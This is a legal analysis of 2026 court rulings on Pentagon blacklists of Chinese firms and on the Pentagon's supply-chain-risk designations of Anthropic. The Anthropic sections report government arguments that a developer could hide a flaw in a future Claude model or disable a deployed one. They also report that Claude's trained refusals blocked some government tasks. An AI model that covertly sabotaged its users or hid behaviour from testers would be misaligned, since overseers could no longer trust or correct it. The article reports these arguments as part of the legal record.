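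The clause on "any other entities" could leave companies with even fewer grounds to challenge a listing. The Pentagon did not rely on it against Hesai or DJI. The clause resembles the express delegations that courts must respect under Loper Bright, although a judge would still have to decide whether it has limits.

### The appeals of August 2026

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, issued on August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the subsidies made DJI eligible for listing. It also rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said had the same status. An agency must explain why it departs from its earlier decisions, but the Pentagon had made no decision about those companies.

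The appeals court reversed on whether DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation on that point, and Friedman had found reasons elsewhere in the public record, but a court can uphold an agency only on the reasons the agency gave. The appeals court sent the case back to him to examine the classified version, so he may yet uphold the listing for reasons DJI has never seen. It left him to decide whether DJI or its lawyers may have some access to that version.

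Four days later, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. A company whose reputation has been damaged must also show that the government took away a legal right or largely shut it out of its business, a test lawyers call "stigma-plus". The judges relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices forbidding shops to sell a woman alcohol. They found that Hesai had likewise suffered a damaging label and lost a right, because the law automatically excludes listed companies from some federal contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted.

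DJI faced the same exclusion as Hesai but lost its due process claim. On appeal it argued only that the listing had shut it out of its business. The court rejected that argument, citing testimony that DJI held 90% of the global consumer drone market. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote both opinions, and DJI would probably have won if it had made Hesai's argument about notice.

Two cases about terrorist designations determined what notice and chance to respond the Pentagon owed Hesai. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), two Iranian opposition organizations challenged their designation as a foreign terrorist organization. The court held that before a designation is final, the Secretary of State must tell the group it is coming, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing, unless the government shows a specific need to do so afterward.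 In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), the court ruled for a group seeking removal from the list because the group had not seen the unclassified evidence in time to answer it, even though it had submitted evidence of its own. In 2014 the court applied these rules outside terrorism, to a presidential order that blocked a company's purchase of four other companies.

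The Pentagon argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties to the Chinese state, such as by moving assets into new firms. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do so. Friedman had called any lack of notice harmless because Hesai could not say what else it would have submitted. The appeals court disagreed because Hesai had not seen the new evidence it would have needed to answer.

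Because the court decided the case on notice, it did not rule on the meaning of section 1260H. Foretek (2026) reported in *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* that the panel had seriously questioned the Pentagon's broad interpretation at the March hearing. For now, "substantial military application" is one trial judge's reading, which other judges need not follow.

### What a win on notice is worth

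The D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's 2024 listing back to the Pentagon without canceling it. It had done the same in the two terrorism cases, citing foreign policy and national security. It added that canceling the listing would matter less because the Pentagon had also put Hesai on the June 2026 list. Hesai therefore remains excluded from contracts, and the Pentagon can reach the same decision after sending Hesai the evidence and considering its reply.

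The Iranian groups' experience suggests what can happen after a listed group wins in court. After the 2001 ruling, the Secretary of State heard the People's Mojahedin's objections and designated it again, and the court upheld that decision in 2003. The group won again in 2010 but had to return to court in 2012 to obtain a deadline for a new decision. The Secretary removed it from the list that September.

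Notice matters most when the government has its facts wrong, as it did about WuXi. The Pentagon published one sentence of reasons, and WuXi first saw the underlying report during its lawsuit. The report stated that a Chinese state company's fund owned 5.32% of WuXi, but its sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated the real stake at about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company. The report also treated laboratory work for drug companies as a partnership with Chinese universities. Judge James Boasberg remarked that the same logic could make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company.

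WuXi could have pointed out the mistake about the fund in a short letter if it had seen the report first. Instead it needed a preliminary injunction, which Boasberg granted on August 7, 2026, because the listing was probably arbitrary and capricious. He left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again with an accurate explanation. Advance notice would help Hesai less, because its main dispute is over what the statute means and how much evidence it requires.

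WuXi's injunction is still more valuable than Hesai's victory because it suspends the listing while the case continues. Boasberg found that drug companies rarely return to a supplier they have left, so a later win cannot repair the damage. The D.C. Circuit left Hesai's listing in place without weighing what Hesai would lose in the meantime. That is the weakest part of the decision, since the court had just held that the label does real harm.

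The ruling gives a strong due process claim to any company that the Pentagon listed in June without first showing it the evidence, and Hesai can make the same complaint about its own June listing. The court did not decide whether a company with no interest in federal contracts can bring this claim. American companies can also cite the decision if the Pentagon labels them a security risk without warning.

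## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic: the California case

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that endanger government systems. No American company had received it before. On August 27, nine days after the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, relied on that decision in ruling for Anthropic. She held that the designation violated the APA, the First and Fifth Amendments, and the statute the Pentagon had invoked, and she canceled it. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713.

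### The dispute over two uses of Claude

According to facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had fewer restrictions than the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a use.

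In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

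Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, where a mistake would be grave, and argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the Pentagon's position that the department, not a private company, must decide which tasks its AI tools can perform safely. Lin did not have to settle that question because both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from another company.

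### From the ultimatum to the designation

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the abandoned reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. On February 26 Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

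The next day, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

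The Pentagon did the paperwork after the announcement. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risks of using Anthropic, and the next day Hegseth signed a formal designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. His letter reached Anthropic on March 4. It gave the company 30 days to appeal but did not include the memo. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to defense contractors' contracts.

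More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It sued in California on March 9 over the section 3252 designation and the two posts, and filed a petition in Washington over the parallel designation.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, before the Pentagon had produced its full record. She found that the record "strongly suggests" the stated reasons were a pretext for retaliation (Breaking Defense, 2026). The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred agencies from carrying out either post or the designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

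### What section 3252 allows

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack through their suppliers. The section defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could "sabotage" a national security system, plant malicious functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it, to spy on the system or disrupt it. These systems include those the government uses in intelligence, military command and weapons.

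If the Secretary of Defense finds such a risk, he may exclude the supplier from contracts for these systems and for the information technology that goes into them. Section 3252 gives him no power over other agencies' purchases, and he cannot use it to stop defense contractors from dealing with the supplier in work unrelated to these systems.

Before barring a company from contracts (debarment), the government normally gives it notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 omits both, presumably because Congress expected the targets to be hostile foreigners. It relies instead on checks within the government. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also notify congressional committees and explain which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.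 The Pentagon's regulations also require a joint recommendation from specified officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

### The ban on dealing with Anthropic

Government lawyers conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. They argued that Lin could not review the ban because it was not final agency action. They said Hegseth could not have meant his post literally, since he had no power to issue such an order.

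Lin held that the post met the test in *Bennett v. Spear*. The head of the department had announced a settled decision, and contractors had to obey it immediately. The Pentagon could also have enforced it quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that kept using Claude. She cited *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed an Environmental Protection Agency press release because it announced a binding change in the evidence the agency would consider. She reasoned that if an official's lack of authority made an order unreviewable, courts could never stop officials from exceeding their authority.

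The evidence supports Lin's reading. Several law firms had warned clients that the post might require them to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. When she asked in March whether the government would accept an order against this part of the post, its lawyer refused. If the department thought the ban had no legal effect, it could easily have withdrawn it.

Lin found it a "close call" whether Hegseth's other instruction, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, was also final when he posted it. She did not decide the question, because she found the designation unlawful whether it dated from the post or from the formal documents of March 3.

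### Whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk

Michael reasoned in his memo that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military by insisting on its two limits, and that this met the statutory definition. Lin rejected that reading because sabotage and subversion are covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Senate report on the 2010 law focused on counterfeit parts and malicious code. In its 2012 instructions for the new power, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

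In court, the government relied more on the argument that Anthropic could not be trusted. It said a company this hostile might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had reportedly questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the Pentagon call it for permission whenever it wanted an exception to the two limits. The government added that because language models are opaque, Anthropic could hide a flaw in the next version of Claude without the Pentagon noticing. It asked Lin to be "most deferential" to its prediction, arguing that judging such risks is the Pentagon's specialty.

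Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found nothing in this case that warranted it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it, and the Pentagon decides when to install one. It offered no evidence that the tests would miss a hidden flaw, and its audit of the existing models had apparently found no tampering. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's opaque model. That left only Anthropic's public criticism and stubborn bargaining to set it apart from other suppliers. Lin thought if those were enough, the Secretary could use section 3252 against any contractor he found difficult, and the ordinary protections against debarment would mean little.

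The concern about updates is the most serious part of the government's case. Testers can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden, and nobody can yet read a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. The statute also covers a "risk", so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic had already tampered with anything. An appeals court that defers more readily to military predictions could therefore disagree with Lin on this point, though the government submitted little to support its prediction.

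### The missing safeguards

The designation would have failed even if Anthropic had met the definition. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not available, but the administrative record had no evidence that anyone had considered any. His six identical letters to congressional committees also omitted the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude and accept Anthropic's offer to help with the transition.

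The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Michael did not mention this concern in his memo, and Lin pointed out that the rules already bar most subcontracts above $45,000 with debarred companies.

The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. Pentagon regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments during reorganizations in 2025, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulation, and an agency must follow its own regulations until it changes them.

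Government lawyers argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Under the APA, courts overlook mistakes that clearly made no difference. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. She quoted the *Hesai* ruling, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to presume that a chance to respond would have changed nothing.

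### The finding of pretext

Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious under *State Farm*, because the Pentagon gave implausible reasons, contradicted its own evidence and ignored the milder options. She found that the reasons appeared to be a pretext, a finding courts seldom make.

The leading example of a pretextual agency explanation is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the explanation was contrived, and that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions".

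Lin relied first on timing. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and Hegseth signed the designation a day later. Apart from the two posts and a contractor's background report, the Pentagon's supporting documents dated from March 2 or later. The report, dated February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later described. The government had not documented any supply chain concerns in several years of working with Anthropic.

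The government answered that officials may have a preference before they begin a formal decision, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). In that case, the Department of Homeland Security ended an immigration program a second time after a court found its first explanation inadequate. The Supreme Court thought the six weeks the department took to reconsider were enough for a genuine review, but the Pentagon's one business day is much harder to defend.

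The Pentagon also changed its explanation. Michael's memo and a declaration he signed on March 17 warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A week later, in a second declaration, Michael dropped this claim and discussed only future updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". The Pentagon had to defend the explanation it gave when it acted, but it had abandoned most of that explanation.

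Lin treated Michael's March 4 email as further evidence because he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" two days before writing that a deal was close. The email was not in the administrative record, but judges can go beyond the record when there are signs of bad faith. The email alone would be weak evidence, since Michael could have believed that Anthropic was dangerous under its own terms and safe under the Pentagon's. But that explanation conflicts with the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract required, because signing a contract would not have removed that risk.

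The government's later conduct raised the same question. In April it discussed working with Anthropic on the Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. (Commerce restricted a later version for part of June.) The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would work with a suspected saboteur.

### Retaliation and lack of notice

On its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

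The government argued that it had responded to a contract dispute and would have reached the same view of Anthropic if the company had refused its terms in private. Lin disagreed. The two limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a danger, and the private emails stayed respectful. Officials first raised the supply chain issue after the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post.

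The chronology is less clear than Lin's account suggests. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied the threat to the contract terms. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to force the military "to obey their Terms of Service", which sounds like a complaint about the contract. Lin read "strong-arm", which appears in both posts, as a reference to public pressure, but it could equally describe hard bargaining. Her best evidence is Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government then had to prove that Anthropic's speech made no difference, so any remaining doubt about motive counted against its case.

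Courts give the government more room to penalize speech by its own employees and contractors, because it has to manage its work. Lin declined to apply that more lenient test because barring a company from all federal business, and from private business with defense contractors, goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had recently ruled for the government in a similar dispute. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), it found that hostile remarks in talking points accompanying an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate national security basis. Lin distinguished that case, reasoning that Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the orders themselves.

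Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, covered the July 30 hearing on these issues live. Judge Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Lin quoted the exchange in her order as a warning about where the government's argument led.

The due process ruling follows *Hesai* closely. Anthropic had suffered a damaging public label and lost its right to compete for federal work, so the government had to give it notice and a chance to reply before acting, unless the matter was urgent. The Pentagon could not show urgency because it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and controlled when it installed new models. The main danger described in Michael's memo was that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model, and with notice Anthropic could have explained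 at once that it had no way to do so. In the March opinion, Lin had been blunter about the President's order, calling it "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process", as quoted in a legal commentary on Chambers.

### Section 558 and the other agencies

Trump's order applied far beyond the Pentagon, but the President is not an agency under the APA. Anthropic therefore sued the agencies that had carried out the order. It relied on section 558(b), which forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order unless "authorized by law". The agencies replied that choosing software was "internal IT housekeeping", not an order.

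Lin found that nine agencies had issued final orders and broken this rule: the Pentagon, the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Several had announced that they were following the President, and each had ruled itself out as an Anthropic customer. On this claim, she ruled for the Health, Commerce and Veterans Affairs departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA because the record did not show that they had made final decisions.

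The difference between the two groups is slight in places. Veterans Affairs suspended Claude only "until further guidance", which sounds provisional. But the Health Department told staff it would be disabling Claude, and Homeland Security told staff to block access to Anthropic's tools. It is hard to see why only Homeland Security's action was final. The distinction mattered little, because all five agencies still lost on the First and Fifth Amendment claims. Four other defendants, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim because Anthropic conceded there was no evidence that they had taken part.

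Anthropic lost one claim against every defendant, its argument that Trump acted ultra vires because neither the Constitution nor any statute lets a president order the whole government to stop using a company's products. Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had mentioned some procurement laws only in passing and had not sued under them. Lin's ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could order agencies to drop a supplier for a lawful reason and after fair notice.

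### What would survive a partial reversal

The constitutional claims and the APA claims support different parts of the judgment. Anthropic's position is strongest on the ban on commercial dealings, because the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. Its position on the section 3252 designation is also strong. Lin found that the designation did not meet the statutory definition, skipped required steps and lacked honest reasons. Any one of these findings would be enough to set it aside under the APA, even if an appeals court rejected both constitutional claims.

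The ruling against the President's order has no such backup. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out the order because she found that it was retaliatory and that Anthropic had no notice. Her section 558 ruling depends on the same findings, since the constitutional violations were her only reason for holding that the agencies' orders were not "authorized by law." If a higher court decided that Trump was reacting to the contract terms, and that Anthropic was not entitled to notice before losing federal customers, agencies outside the Pentagon could drop Claude again.

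*Loper Bright* played almost no part in the case. Lin never cited it, although she interpreted section 3252 independently, as *Loper Bright* requires. The government sought deference for its prediction that Anthropic might commit sabotage, and *Loper Bright* did not change how courts treat such predictions. The government would probably have lost on the definition under *Chevron* too, because Michael's memo was informal and conflicted with the Pentagon's own 2012 account of the statute. The cases that mattered were *State Farm*, *Department of Commerce* and *Hesai*, along with the First Amendment precedents.

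### The remedy and the appeal

Lin issued her remedy in a separate order on August 27. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she declared the government's actions unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing the directives. She also vacated the designation, the ban on commercial dealings and the agencies' orders, and sent the designation back to the Pentagon.

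The government had asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon without canceling it, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Hesai*. Lin distinguished that case because the D.C. Circuit had found only a procedural error, while the Pentagon had also misapplied the statute to Anthropic. The government could not name any harm from the five months in which her March injunction had suspended the designation.

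Government lawyers also argued that vacatur made an injunction unnecessary. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court suggested that a judge should not add an injunction when vacatur fully solves the problem. Lin found that it did not in this case. Vacatur cancels an agency's action, so it could not cancel the President's order or stop agencies from obeying it again. She refused the government's request to suspend the injunction for seven days.

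The Pentagon can still choose another AI company, let its agreement with Anthropic expire or end it by lawful means, as the government technology news site MeriTalk stressed in its report on the ruling. The ruling restored Anthropic's right to compete for federal work but does not guarantee it any. If the Pentagon stops choosing Claude, Anthropic would have to prove that retaliation was the reason, without the public posts that helped it in this case. The Pentagon could also try to designate Anthropic again, but it would need evidence of possible sabotage, a risk assessment by the right official, a real discussion of alternatives, and advance notice to the company. Under Lin's reading of the statute, a dispute over contract terms would not be enough, however carefully the Pentagon documented it.

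The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Later that month, the Ninth Circuit put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit had decided the parallel one. The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25, but on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

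It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August judgment. The usual 60-day deadline would have been October 26. The Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, written a week before that deadline, describes the Ninth Circuit case as ongoing but mentions only the April appeal. That appeal may now be moot, because it concerns the preliminary injunction, which a final judgment usually replaces.

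## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic: the D.C. Circuit case

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes on March 3, 2026, but Judge Lin could review only one of the designations. The other was made under section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which requires suppliers to bring challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, and on September 25 it upheld it, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, No. 26-1049, reported at 192 F.4th 537. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, even though Lin canceled the parallel designation in August.

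The two statutes define the risk in different words, which explains part of the judges' disagreement. But the judges also disagreed about the evidence, the alternatives, the timing of notice and the Pentagon's motives, and the legal tests for these are much more similar.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the 2018 act about a year after the government ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Section 4713 gives the head of any executive agency a power like the one section 3252 gives the Secretary of Defense. It applies to information technology in general, while section 3252 applies only to national security systems and what goes into them.

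Section 3252 requires the risk to come from "an adversary", as Just Security notes, but the 2018 definition that the D.C. Circuit quotes refers to "any person". The 2018 definition also adds extracting data to the list of sabotage and malicious functions, and ends that list with "or otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The person must do this so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way the product works. An American company with no foreign ties is plainly a "person", so the dispute over the definition came down to the word "manipulate".

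Like section 3252, section 4713 (U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) requires written findings that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must also jointly recommend the exclusion after reviewing any available risk assessment.

Section 4713, unlike section 3252, normally requires the agency head to notify the supplier and give it 30 days to object before deciding. Hegseth used an exception that allows an agency head to "temporarily delay" the notice after finding that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency head must still provide the notice, and consider any reply, as soon as practicable afterward.

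### A review provision modeled on the APA

Under section 1327 of title 41, a supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit for review of these decisions, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The section bars every other form of judicial review of action under section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

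The grounds for overturning a decision come almost word for word from section 706 of the APA. The court must hold an exclusion unlawful if it is arbitrary and capricious, violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's statutory authority or was made without a required procedure. It must do the same if the exclusion lacks "substantial support" in the administrative record as a whole or in classified information that the government gives the court. The APA applies a similar test mainly to decisions made after a formal hearing, so Congress gave suppliers slightly more protection here than the APA would have.

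The Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the sentence in section 706 that requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Section 1327 omits that sentence, but this probably matters little, because a court cannot decide whether an agency exceeded its authority without deciding what the statute means. Anthropic was in a much better position in this court than it would have been in challenging Commerce's export letter, which section 4821 shielded from ordinary review.

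### The April order

On March 11 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation while the case continued. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8, in an unsigned statement with no recorded dissent. A court weighing such a request considers whether the petitioner is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a suspension, and how a suspension would affect the government and the public. The panel called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not predict who would win.

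The D.C. Circuit decided Anthropic's request to suspend the designation on the balance of harms. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But it noted Amodei's public statement that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected, and a news report that the dispute had brought Anthropic downloads and business. It described the danger to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and limited to one company's finances. A suspension, by contrast, would have forced the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during an active conflict. The panel treated the harm behind Anthropic's constitutional claims as mainly financial too, since the company had not shown that the designation was discouraging it from speaking.

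The panel also told both sides to address whether it had jurisdiction, because section 1327 allows review of a "covered procurement action," whereas Hegseth had issued a general determination. It asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. In September the court decided the merits and found that Anthropic could shape how Claude behaves.

The order came 13 days after Lin's preliminary injunction, which had suspended the section 3252 designation. MeriTalk reported that the surviving section 4713 designation still blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. The Pentagon had been able to exclude Claude under that section the whole time, which weakens Lin's later point that the government could not name any harm from her injunction.

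### What the majority held

At the oral argument on May 19, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI models could justify treating them as a risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Hegseth formally refused to reconsider on June 3, and later that month the court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first. In September Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined.

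The majority gave the verbs their ordinary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the judges read "manipulate" as to skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. Neither meaning requires malice or concealment. Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse to do, so on this reading it manipulates Claude to deny its users some functions. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

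The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed such a risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into the model, including a refusal to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out tasks for government users. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's report that quotes the opinion at length, describes the third piece of evidence, the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation, which Lin had discounted. Press reports that Anthropic itself put in the record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that it raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood.

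Anthropic answered that it has no "back door" or remote "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon has installed. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

This part of the opinion combines two kinds of restriction. Anthropic trains some refusals into Claude, but its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were contract terms, and Lin had treated it as undisputed that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The evidence that Claude had refused other tasks shows that Anthropic can build in a refusal when it wants to, though not that Claude would have refused these uses. The statute requires only a risk, so the majority's inference is reasonable, but it would apply to any AI company that trains its models to refuse anything.

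On alternatives, the majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

Anthropic also argued that nothing had been urgent enough to justify skipping advance notice. The majority held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent a further notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had rejected the reply, so Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic afterward.

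On the First Amendment, Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but they found no connection between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements" but thought such rhetoric was a poor guide to whether an action is lawful. He added that the post complained mainly about Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use. That finding also defeats most of the pretext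 argument, because it means the Pentagon's stated reason was its real one.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, a Republican appointee like her two colleagues, would have canceled the designation because she concluded that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly reports that she argued it did, probably because of a typing error. She did not reach the First Amendment because she would have decided the case on the statute.

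Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes her central argument. "Manipulate" can mean operating something, as when a person turns a doorknob, or interfering by deception. She thought both senses "linguistically possible", so the judges had to choose the one that best fits the surrounding text. In the statute, the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts usually read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and these items suggest intentional subversion. She concluded that Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

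She also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. Under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on its product poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. The company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority's best textual evidence is the difference between the two statutes. Congress could have copied the 2010 definition, but it wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where the older law had "an adversary" and "subvert". Judges usually assume that such a change has a purpose. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under what it considered the narrower section 3252.

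But the change from "adversary" to "any person" makes sense even without the majority's reading, since a disloyal employee of an American supplier can also sabotage a product. And if "manipulate" covers every way of controlling what a product does, Congress had little reason to list sabotage and malicious functions. Henderson's reading makes no word redundant, and seems slightly better than the majority's.

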